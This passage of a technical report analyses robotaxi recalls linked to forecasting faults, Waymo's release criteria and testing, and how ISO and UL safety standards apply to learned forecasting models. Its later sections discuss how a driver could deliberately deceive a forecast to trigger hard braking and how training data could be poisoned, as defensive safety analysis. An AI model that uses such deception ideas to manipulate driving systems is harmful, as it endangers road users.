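Pausing first and then restarting on slower roads was a sensible way to limit the risk. But Zoox put driverless cars back on those roads a day before it confirmed the root cause, so it was relying on the accuracy of simulations in which the problem did not occur at lower speeds.

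The report also leaves unclear why speed mattered. The software may have produced the overconfident forecast only above 40 mph, or it may have made the same mistake at lower speeds, where the car still had time to correct it. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 29 metres from 45 mph. If the software also made the mistake at lower speeds, keeping to slower roads would have prevented collisions but not wrong forecasts.

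In four days of testing, Zoox could simulate a great many encounters with a car that creeps out of a driveway and stops beside a fast road, but it probably had very few real ones. The strength of the evidence from these tests therefore depends largely on how realistically the simulated drivers hesitated, crept and stopped. Zoox did not publish how many simulations it ran, how much they varied or what result counted as a pass.

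### Comparing the three fixes

| Recall | Trigger | Days from crash to fix | Evidence offered for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 22E-072 | A speeding car went straight on from a right-turn lane | 33 | The company's finding that the new software would have avoided the crash |
| Waymo, 24E-013 | A pickup towed backwards stayed at an angle across two lanes | 9 to the first cars, 32 to the last | The company's statement that it had tested and validated the update |
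| Zoox, 25E-029 | A car crept out of a driveway and stopped while the robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph | 8 to 9 | Simulation, test cars with safety drivers and an internal safety clearance |

The number of days is a poor measure of how well each company responded. Cruise took the longest, but it had already stopped its cars from making the manoeuvre that led to the crash. Waymo started installing its fix much sooner but apparently left its cars running as before. Safety depends on how often cars with the old software could still meet the dangerous situation, and both the temporary restrictions and the date of the fix affect that.

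The time a company took to release a fix doesn't show how broadly the fix applies or how well it was tested. Cruise released its update through its normal process, so some of the 33 days may have been spent on unrelated changes. Zoox provided the best evidence of the three because it named the kinds of test it ran, but that evidence is still limited. None of the companies reported whether the new forecasts were worse in other situations, such as when a creeping car does pull out.

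### Other recalls attributed to forecasts

At least three more recalls up to December 2026 involved forecasts, and in two of them the result was unnecessary braking.

In August 2024, Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its cars because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up quickly from behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible reasons: a wrong forecast of the following road user's path, less precise sensor readings at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) identifies eight collisions that might be related. According to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*, NHTSA examined 7,632 reports of hard braking and found 10 crashes, with four injuries. Cruise argued that its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers. It disagreed with NHTSA's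 conclusion but filed the recall to close the investigation. Cruise's software updates had changed detection, forecasting and planning, so the resulting improvement cannot be credited to better forecasts alone.

Zoox filed a similar recall in March 2025. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025) records that the software could brake too hard because it "incorrectly anticipated a collision". NHTSA found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, who include motorcyclists. In one, on 28 April 2024, a motorcyclist was riding between lanes in San Francisco. The motorcyclist came up quickly behind a Zoox test car and crossed from the left of the lane to the right, and the car braked hard. According to Zoox's chronology, the company introduced a temporary measure the next day, then updated its test cars 93 days after the collision and its driverless robotaxis after 193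 days. These updates took far longer than the Las Vegas fix, although Zoox reported no further cases in the meantime.

Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 is more revealing, because a change to the forecasting software exposed a problem elsewhere. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The recall covered 3,067 ADS units. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault but no collisions.

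An open-loop test of the new forecasts would probably have missed the fault, because the harm came from how another part of the software used them. A closed-loop test could have caught it, but only if the scenarios included stopped school buses and the test checked whether the car stayed put. Engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in cars passing school buses. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first known event, and finished on 17 November. Waymo said the fix stopped the car from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but did not say whether it had also changed the forecasts.

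The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether it had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The later violations could have had a different cause, which NHTSA is also investigating. Still, they are a good reason not to take a company's statement that it has validated a fix as proof that the behaviour has stopped.

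The number of forecasting recalls is uncertain because it depends on how companies describe their faults. In August 2026, Avride, another self-driving car developer, recalled 223 units that could move into an adjacent lane without leaving enough room for the vehicle there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes this to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres made "with high confidence". The underlying fault could be an overconfident forecast of the other vehicle's motion, but Avride did not mention forecasting.

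It is also unclear whether Zoox's December 2025 recall for unnecessary lane crossings involved a forecasting failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists the software's mislabelling of double-parked vehicles as one cause. Such a label is in effect a forecast if the planner uses it to predict that the vehicle will stay where it is, but Zoox described the problem as one of labelling. An engineer looking for forecasting failures in NHTSA's records would have to read the descriptions closely, and even then some would be too vague to classify.

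## How Waymo decides that a software release is safe to deploy

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all Waymo employees, describe the twelve acceptance criteria Waymo uses to decide whether new software may go on the road, and the three levels of staff who apply them. The title refers to vehicle standards and regulation, which define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk. Waymo applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new cities and new vehicle models. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, no self-driving company had released this much detail before.

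Waymo's release process is well suited to finding chance errors in ordinary traffic, although several such faults still reached the road in 2025 and 2026. It is much less clear how the process would find a forecasting weakness that someone could exploit deliberately.

### The twelve criteria

Waymo divides hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers the vehicle, its sensors and computers, and the main design choices in its software. The behavioural layer covers how the car drives. The operational layer includes rider support, remote assistance and maintenance.

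| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design limits and foreseeable misuse | All three |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Architectural |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement | All three |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start | Behavioural |
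| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers | Behavioural |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Behavioural |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Behavioural |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Behavioural |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury | Behavioural |
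| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible harm | Architectural, behavioural |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected driving | All three |
| 12. Field safety | New problems in cars already on the road | All three |

None of the criteria is about forecasting alone. Waymo mostly judges the driving that results from a forecast, so a wrong forecast counts against a release if it makes the car drive badly. This avoids the main weakness of displacement error, but a bad forecast can go unnoticed if, by luck, it causes no problem.

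Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets and argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. The criterion for high-severity situations has a placeholder, "frequency (>X% per grouping)", where a threshold would go. They also write that the criteria are "not intended to be sufficient" for deciding that a system is safe, because the criteria depend on other processes and tools that the paper leaves out. An outsider can therefore judge whether Waymo checks sensible things, but not how well a particular release performed.

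### Who approves a release

Each criterion has a specialist owner who recommends targets and writes a report on the release under review. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reads the twelve reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before each evaluation starts, which makes them harder to relax after a disappointing result.

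The Board can approve a release with limits. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, or cap the number of miles the fleet may drive. A cap limits the harm from an error in the predictions. For example, if a release would cause one serious crash per 5 million miles, a cap of 1 million miles would limit the expected number of serious crashes to 0.2.

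The committee and the Board weigh the twelve results by judgement, without a formula. Favarò and colleagues say that such different risks cannot currently be added up in a single figure. A release can fall short on one measure and still go ahead, although they report that single events have blocked deployments. Judgement lets experienced people act on a worrying detail that an average would hide, but nobody outside the company could reproduce the decision, even with all twelve reports.

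A separate team writes Waymo's safety case, which argues that the whole process is sound. The team's leaders are certified safety experts who did not develop or run the tests. The owners of the criteria then check that the team has described their methods correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. This separation helps because people often miss flaws in methods they designed. Favarò and colleagues describe these reviewers as internal, though, so they are independent of the test teams but not of Waymo.

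Other companies have published parts of their own approach. Favarò and colleagues cite two developers of self-driving lorries: Aurora, for the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik, for a commitment to validating its safety decisions. Waymo says the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready to deploy.

### Testing the car against an attentive driver

Waymo has published the most detail about collision avoidance testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that Waymo used before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Waymo may have changed the details since, but the 2025 criterion still compares the car with a reference driver in conflicts that other road users start.

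Engineers collected such conflicts from crash databases, recordings of ordinary people driving, and Waymo's own test drives. They staged many of them on a closed track and recorded the sensor data, then sometimes changed the other vehicle's position or speed in the recording to make the conflict more urgent. They simulated the sensor data for scenes that were too dangerous or impractical to stage. They then ran the new release, including its detection, forecasting and planning software, on all these scenes in simulation. If a bad forecast made the car brake too late, the simulation would show a collision.

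The reference driver is a mathematical model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents someone sober who is looking at the danger when it begins. Its response time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. Researchers fitted the model to data from human drivers who were looking at the road. A smaller value of *a* makes the reference driver respond sooner, which makes the test harder. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a driver who responds half a second sooner starts braking or swerving about 6.7 metres earlier. Waymo used a smaller value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The model then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo keeps the best outcome.

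This is a demanding standard because every real driver sometimes looks away, and none can try three manoeuvres and pick the best. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

Waymo compared the software with the model on the number of collisions and the number of collisions likely to cause serious injury. A collision between vehicles counted as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated probability of such an injury was at least 5%. The threshold was 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model on both measures in every group of similar conflicts, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path.

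Grouping scenarios by the kind of conflict prevents good results in one group from hiding bad results in another, but a group's average can still hide bad results within it. Suppose the reference driver collides in 30 of 200 scenarios and the software in 28. The software passes, even if the reference driver easily avoided a collision in five of those 28. Kusano and colleagues considered it impractical to require the software to beat the reference driver in every scenario, partly because the reference driver is always given its best manoeuvre.

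The simulations appear to have been reliable. Waymo ran the same software through the tests about ten times, and the group scores rarely changed by more than 1.5% for collisions or 0.6% for serious injuries. Before each new driverless service began, staff repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with a real car. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did, so that it would not make the software look safer than it was. The track tests used soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so they are weaker evidence about collisions with other vehicles.

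Waymo encountered harder forecasting problems as it prepared for San Francisco. Its cars met 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians there and in downtown Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, where the company already had a driverless service. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. Engineers added scenarios in which a person suddenly steps out of a crowd or a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, both of which are hard to predict from the road user's earlier movement.

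Comparing the software with a reference driver also helps in judging a real crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation and recorded Waymo's report that the child had minor injuries. In 2022, the core scenarios already included people stepping out from behind parked vehicles. An attentive driver might have hit the child too, perhaps at a higher speed, so the collision alone does not show that the software did badly.

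### What collision avoidance testing can miss

Each scenario begins when another road user does something surprising, but a forecast can also fail without any surprising behavior. In 2023, two Waymo cars hit a backwards-facing pickup that was moving steadily behind a tow truck. An attentive driver would probably have passed it without trouble.

Waymo included few scenarios that were easy for the reference driver. Its engineers assumed that the software would succeed in those too, and they wanted scenarios that could separate good responses from poor ones. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that software may fail where a person would not, and they leave such failures to hazard analysis and to simulations based on ordinary driving. That division is reasonable, but it makes a good collision avoidance score weak evidence that the software avoids errors only a machine would make.

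The test also left out some consequences of stopping. Its collision count excluded impacts to the rear of the car and any that occurred while the car was stationary. Kusano and colleagues argued that these exclusions made no difference because the reference driver would have had the same collisions. That is doubtful if the car stopped because of a wrong forecast. In June 2022, an oncoming driver hit the right rear of a Cruise car that had stopped because it forecast the driver's path incorrectly. A person who forecast the path correctly might have kept going. The serious-injury count had no rule excluding rear impacts, so it could have included the worst of these collisions.

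### Collision rates and severe situations

For the fifth criterion, Waymo predicts how many collisions of each severity a release will have per million miles. It counts collisions that occurred and simulates what might have happened in near misses. For example, if a safety driver took over just before a possible collision, engineers can simulate what the car would have done alone. They compare the predicted rate with that of human drivers in similar conditions. They also check whether the release is worse than earlier ones and how it handles particular types of interaction.

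Waymo's record on this measure is good. Tsui reports more than 170 million driverless miles to December 2025, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes than human drivers, depending on severity. By August 2026 the total was 200 million miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo drove most of those miles with older software, so they are relevant to a new release only if it drives in much the same way. A change to the forecasting model could make them a poor guide to the new release's safety.

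The high-severity assessment focuses on situations that could seriously injure someone. Reviewers check whether the tests include the foreseeable ones, how the car performs in them, and how often new ones still turn up. If engineers have logged 1,000 severe situations, and 20 of them are of a type that appears only once in the log, the chance that the next one will be of a new type is about 20/1,000, or 2%, by a standard estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Waymo does not say that it uses this estimate. A falling rate of discovery is still good evidence that few surprises remain in ordinary traffic.

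### Why miles do not limit what an attacker can do

Evidence from mileage works because ordinary driving gives a fair sample of the situations the car will meet later. Let p(x) be how often ordinary traffic produces situation x, per mile, and let F be the set of situations in which the car fails. Then

failure rate = the sum of p(x) over all x in F.

If a fleet drives N miles without a certain type of failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N per mile. At that rate, they would expect three failures in N miles and have only about a 5% chance of seeing none. For 200 million miles, the upper bound is about one failure per 67 million miles.

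An attacker can change how often the car meets each situation x, from p(x) to q(x). If no situation becomes more than c times as common, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of c. Mileage would still give a useful upper limit on the failure rate if c were 2 or 3, but an attacker can make c very large.

An arrangement of vehicles might fool the forecast every time but occur by chance only once in a billion miles. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace the fleet would meet the arrangement about once in ten years, and would have an 82% chance of not meeting it in 200 million miles. If someone set it up on a street that 300 of the cars use each day, the fleet would meet it 300 times a day, so c would be about a million. Even an entirely accurate mileage record would not have shown the danger beforehand.

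The driving record includes tricks people have already tried. If pranksters have been stepping in front of robotaxis for years, their attempts are part of the driving distribution p(x), and a low crash rate is decent evidence that the cars can handle them. That evidence weakens once someone finds a method that works and others copy it. To limit that risk, engineers have to search for failures as an attacker would and measure how much effort it takes to find one.

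### Where a deceptive driver would fall

Suppose a driver in the next lane weaves slightly to make a Waymo car forecast a cut-in. The car brakes hard, and a van hits it from behind. The weaving driver never enters the car's lane or touches its software. Favarò and colleagues do not discuss a case like this, though several criteria could apply to it.

Cybersecurity is the only criterion written with attackers in mind. Waymo considers whether an attack could "locate an inroad" and exploit a vulnerability, how difficult that would be, and how much harm would follow. This assessment is similar to the threat analysis that vehicle cybersecurity rules require. The weaving driver doesn't need an inroad, because the car is designed to monitor nearby traffic. Waymo could still count the forecasting weakness as a vulnerability, since the architectural layer includes design choices in the software that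 interprets the scene. But the harm arises from how the car drives, and Waymo applies the cybersecurity criterion only to the architectural layer.

Collision avoidance testing is part of the behavioural layer and ignores the other driver's motive, so a deliberate cut-in is tested the same way as a careless one. In this example, though, the driver never cuts in, so there is no conflict for the reference driver to respond to. Kusano and colleagues also excluded later collisions with road users who were not part of the original conflict, such as the van.

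System safety seems the best fit because it applies to all three layers and its analyses include foreseeable misuse and weaknesses in a system that is working as designed. Analysts estimate risk from the severity and probability of harm. They would struggle to estimate the probability here, because it depends on what people decide to do and on whether a working method becomes known.

Two other criteria might catch the effects. One counts needless braking against a release as impeded progress, especially near fast roads. The other, which covers bugs, is more promising because Waymo judges each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. A rare forecasting failure could therefore get urgent attention, but only after someone had found and reported it.

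The uncertainty matters because each criterion has its own owner. The cybersecurity owner might reasonably leave the weaving driver to the people who test driving behaviour, and those people might concentrate on conflicts that human drivers create by accident. Waymo may well test for such deception without saying so publicly, since details could help an attacker, but its public criteria do not make anyone clearly responsible for doing so.

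### Checks on board the car

The onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it, and may catch some effects of a weakness that reviewers missed. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the largest AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car cannot undo a mistake by starting again. He considers it risky to rely on a single end-to-end system.

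Waymo describes two components that interpret the scene. One combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and identifies objects. The other is a vision-language model, which can interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed the World Decoder, which produces the forecasts, the car's path and signals for checking that path.

The protection this check gives depends on what else it uses, which Waymo does not explain. If it measures the distance to nearby objects directly, it could reject a path that comes too close to a vehicle, whatever the forecast. But if it relies on the decoder's forecast, the same forecasting error that led the decoder to choose a path could lead the check to approve it.

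Even an independent check might not help against the weaving driver. A check for collisions ahead would probably allow hard braking, because braking hard keeps the car clear of everything in front of it. Three types of sensor would not expose the deception either, because the other vehicle is real and all three would record its movements correctly.

Waymo trains and tests its driving software with a simulator and a "Critic", a set of models that search recordings for poor driving. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model, so both improvements and mistakes can spread quickly between them. If the model underestimates how often a creeping car stops, the simulator may produce too few cars that stop, and the Critic may not flag a car that drives as if they will keep going. Recordings of real driving are a partial safeguard because they show what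 the other driver did next.

### The school bus recall

The school bus recall of December 2025 shows how the process worked on a real fault. The 20 August release included a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. It should have gone through the review that Favarò and colleagues describe, which includes testing whether the software complies with traffic law.

Waymo's timeline, in its recall report to NHTSA, shows where the later safeguards took effect:

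1. In mid-September, Waymo deployed the release broadly.
2. On 22 September, field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.
3. In October, engineers found the cause and developed a fix.
4. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to install the fix outside the normal release schedule.
5. On 2 December, the Safety Board decided on a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

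No case is known from the gradual rollout between 20 August and mid-September, which is not very surprising because a small part of the fleet may meet few stopped school buses in a few weeks. Field monitoring recorded the first case about a week after the broad deployment. Waymo then took 38 days to decide on the fix. It may have needed several cases to recognise the pattern, but the cars apparently kept driving near school buses in the meantime.

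Under the field safety criterion, Waymo can respond to a new problem by suspending part of the service. Austin's school district requested a similar measure on 20 November, three days after Waymo finished installing the fix. It asked the company to stop driving in its area while children were getting on and off buses. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By 1 December the company had received its 20th citation in Austin that school year.

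The violations continued, and Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the Austin total had reached 24 by January. The NTSB is investigating incidents there, including those on 12 and 14 January, in addition to NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into whether the update worked.

Nobody has shown that a forecasting error caused any of these violations. Waymo linked the original fault to a new prediction method but did not report that the predictions were wrong, and the cause of the later cases is still unresolved. The episode is still a reason for caution about forecasting changes, because an update can improve forecasts overall but make the car break the law in a particular situation.

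### Flooded roads and freeway construction zones

Waymo acted faster in April 2026, when an empty car on a 40 mph road detected possible deep floodwater, slowed and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted driving where flooding was likely on the same day, and the Safety Board decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. The restriction was a sensible way to reduce the risk while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

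Freeway construction zones have been harder to deal with. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began updating them on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

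The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. But in November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called them an imminent hazard and noted that the new incidents came after Waymo's corrective action. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101, and also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

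These incidents were not shown to be forecasting errors either. Waymo said that in the spring events its software had failed to recognise construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It has not published a cause for the November incidents. But cars still entered construction zones after two rounds of changes, which suggests that Waymo did not test the changes on enough different closures. A forecasting fix could fail in the same way if engineers tested it only on close variations of the original crash.

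The incidents also show that an overall crash rate can hide a particular weakness. According to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling when the DMV imposed the ban. The rate could fall despite the problems in construction zones because those zones account for a small share of the miles and none of the cars on Route 101 hit anything. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

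## What the safety standards ask of a forecasting model

Waymo chose its own twelve criteria, but industry standards also describe how a developer should show that an automated driving system is safe. Five are relevant to forecasting. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not capable enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. UL 4600 covers the safety case, and ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole driving system. None limits how often a forecast may be wrong, and even together they mostly don't cover deliberate deception.

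One hazard shows how the standards differ. Suppose a car is stopped at the end of a driveway on a 45 mph road, and its driver intends to wait. A robotaxi's forecasting model gives a 98% chance that the car will pull out. The robotaxi brakes hard, and a van hits it from behind. Zoox's crash in Las Vegas began with a similar forecast.

### Faults: ISO 26262

An engineer applying ISO 26262 looks for malfunctions that could produce this forecast. A memory error might change the waiting car's recorded speed from 0 to 4 m/s, or a software bug might give it another car's history. The engineer rates the hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the robotaxi is in situations where that harm could happen, and how easily people could avoid it. Nobody in the robotaxi can override the braking, so only the van's driver could prevent the collision. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity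 level (ASIL), from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development and testing. The evidence would include the hazard rating, the safety requirements derived from it, test results for each requirement, and proof that the computer detects memory errors.

ISO 26262 takes the specification as given. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW developed and won regulatory approval for a system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, illustrates this limitation with potholes. If the specification does not require the car to slow down on bad surfaces, driving too fast over a pothole is not a malfunction, so ISO 26262 leads to no safety requirement about it. Similarly, Uber's software in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions by design, so a check for malfunctions would have found nothing wrong.

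ISO 26262 also calls for engineers to correct every error they find. Werling and colleagues consider this unworkable for detection software, which will always miss a few pedestrians however much engineers improve it. The requirement suits forecasting even less. A waiting driver may not have decided whether to go, so even an excellent model will sometimes be wrong, and a single wrong forecast does not prove that the software has a defect.

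### Insufficient ability: ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can be a limit on how well the system performs or a gap in its specification, such as Uber's failure to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

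*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that an insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when particular conditions, called triggering conditions, activate it. In the example, the insufficiency is the model's overconfidence about cars in driveways, and the triggering condition is a car that edges out beside a fast road and then stops. A fleet can operate with such a weakness for a long time before a triggering condition occurs. Zoox's affected software had been in use for about eight months before the Las Vegas crash.

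ISO 21448 suggests methods for finding both. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applied several of them to a planner, analysing its requirements, the scenarios it would meet and its dependence on other components. For a forecasting model, the analysis of dependencies might show that a half-metre jump in the waiting car's measured position looks like the car starting to pull out. The standard has separate headings for planning algorithms and for sensors and actuators but none for forecasting, so a company has to decide which team analyses it.

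The standard then divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The entries below apply this division to the waiting car.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An empty parked car, which tests show the model handles correctly | A car that noses out beside a fast road and stops, once engineers know the model gets this wrong |
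| **Unknown** | A waiting car with an unusual trailer, which nobody has tested but the model would handle | A waiting car half hidden by a hedge, which would also mislead the model but which nobody has tested |

Testing is meant to shrink both hazardous areas. Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios in simulation, on test drives and in data from cars already in service. Once a scenario is known, they can change the software or restrict where the car drives, as Zoox did when it kept its robotaxis off faster roads. They then test again until the remaining risk is acceptable.

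For the known scenarios, a developer would need results from many versions of the driveway encounter, with different speeds, distances and lengths of creep, and a pass mark for each version. Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, so the developer has to estimate how often they would cause harm. Suppose the developer accepts one needless emergency stop per 100,000 encounters with waiting cars. It would need about 300,000 representative encounters without such a stop to be 95% confident of meeting that target.

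Such a result would be good evidence about ordinary traffic but, like Waymo's mileage, it would not show the limits of what an attacker could do. A developer could reasonably stop testing while thousands of very rare hazardous scenarios remained.

### AI components: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) states that ISO/PAS 8800 covers both the AI model and the AI system around it. It would therefore cover a learned forecasting model, although ISO 26262 would still apply to ordinary hardware and software faults.

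The requirements on data are the most developed part. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, the developer must look for gaps in each dataset, work out which could make the model violate a safety requirement, and specify how to prevent or reduce them. Each data requirement must be traceable to a safety requirement. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, list nine properties that developers should consider. Three of them matter especially for the waiting car:

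- **Completeness:** the data should include cars that wait beside fast roads, at night and partly hidden as well as in plain view.
- **Representativeness:** cars that wait and cars that pull out should appear in realistic proportions, or the model will learn the wrong probabilities.
- **Independence:** the training and test data should not share an encounter, because a model can score well on an encounter it has already seen.

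Robustness means that the model keeps working when conditions vary. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, worked through an example in which a camera system detects stop signs. The system had to locate a sign correctly in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and keep an average precision of at least 0.90 in rain, fog and glare. The verification added artificial haze to the images until average precision fell below 0.90. For the waiting car, an equivalent test would add small errors to its measured position, or remove part of its history, until the model wrongly forecast that the car would pull out.

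Hawkins derived the figures for stop signs from the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles. The same reasoning works for forecasts. Suppose a company accepts one needless emergency stop per 10,000 miles, and its cars pass five waiting cars per mile. That makes 50,000 encounters per permitted stop. If one in ten confidently wrong forecasts leads to an emergency stop, the model may make

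10 / 50,000 = 1 such forecast in 5,000 encounters.

The "one in ten" is the weakest figure here because it depends on the planner, the speed and the traffic. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't supply it. Werling and colleagues point out that the document is written on the assumption that someone has already turned the target for the whole vehicle into targets for its AI components. ISO 21448 recommends this step for self-driving cars, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do it.

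Once the car is in service, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for the developer to collect field data, reassess the risk, review the safety argument periodically and approve the model again after retraining. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several warning signs to monitor, such as falling confidence or inputs unlike the training data. Forecasts are unusually easy to monitor because the car detects within seconds whether the waiting driver pulled out. A company could compare the forecast probabilities with the outcomes, separately for slow and fast roads. This might have revealed Zoox's fault before a crash. The comparison isn't perfect, since a driver may pull out only because the robotaxi has slowed down.

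### The safety case and the whole system: UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. In the waiting car example, the developer might claim that the robotaxi does not brake dangerously for vehicles that stay where they are. The test results and field data described above would support that claim, and the safety case would have to explain why they are sufficient. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements of whether a claim remains true in service. If the robotaxis made needless emergency stops more often than the safety case assumed, the company would have to revisit the claim even if nobody had crashed.

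ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing the complete automated driving system, so the relevant evidence is what the robotaxi does after a wrong forecast. If it slows gently until the other driver's intention is clearer, the forecast would do little harm. An overconfident model could be acceptable in that car but dangerous in one that brakes hard. ISO describes an annex to ISO/TS 5083 as the application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so a developer would normally use the two documents together.

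### Deliberate deception and poisoned data

The standards treat a driver who creeps forward on purpose to make robotaxis brake differently from someone who poisons the training data, which means altering it to make the model misbehave.

| Standard | A driver deceives the forecast | Someone poisons the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Outside its subject, because nothing malfunctions | Left to cybersecurity engineering |
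| ISO 21448 | Not named; the movement itself can count as a triggering condition | Excluded as a cybersecurity threat |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not named in its scope | Not named in its scope, though developers must consider data integrity |
| UL 4600 | The safety case must take security into account, but the methods come from security standards | The same |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Possibly covered by an annex on AI | Possibly covered by the same annex |

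ISO 21448 comes closest to distinguishing misuse from attack. It covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A passenger who opens the door in slow traffic is probably committing foreseeable misuse, and a hacker who alters the software is a cybersecurity threat. The creeping driver doesn't fit any of these categories well, because he is not using the robotaxi and has not broken into it. ISO (2019), a forerunner of the standard that has since been withdrawn, described feature abuse as intentionally altering how the system operates, which he does not do either.

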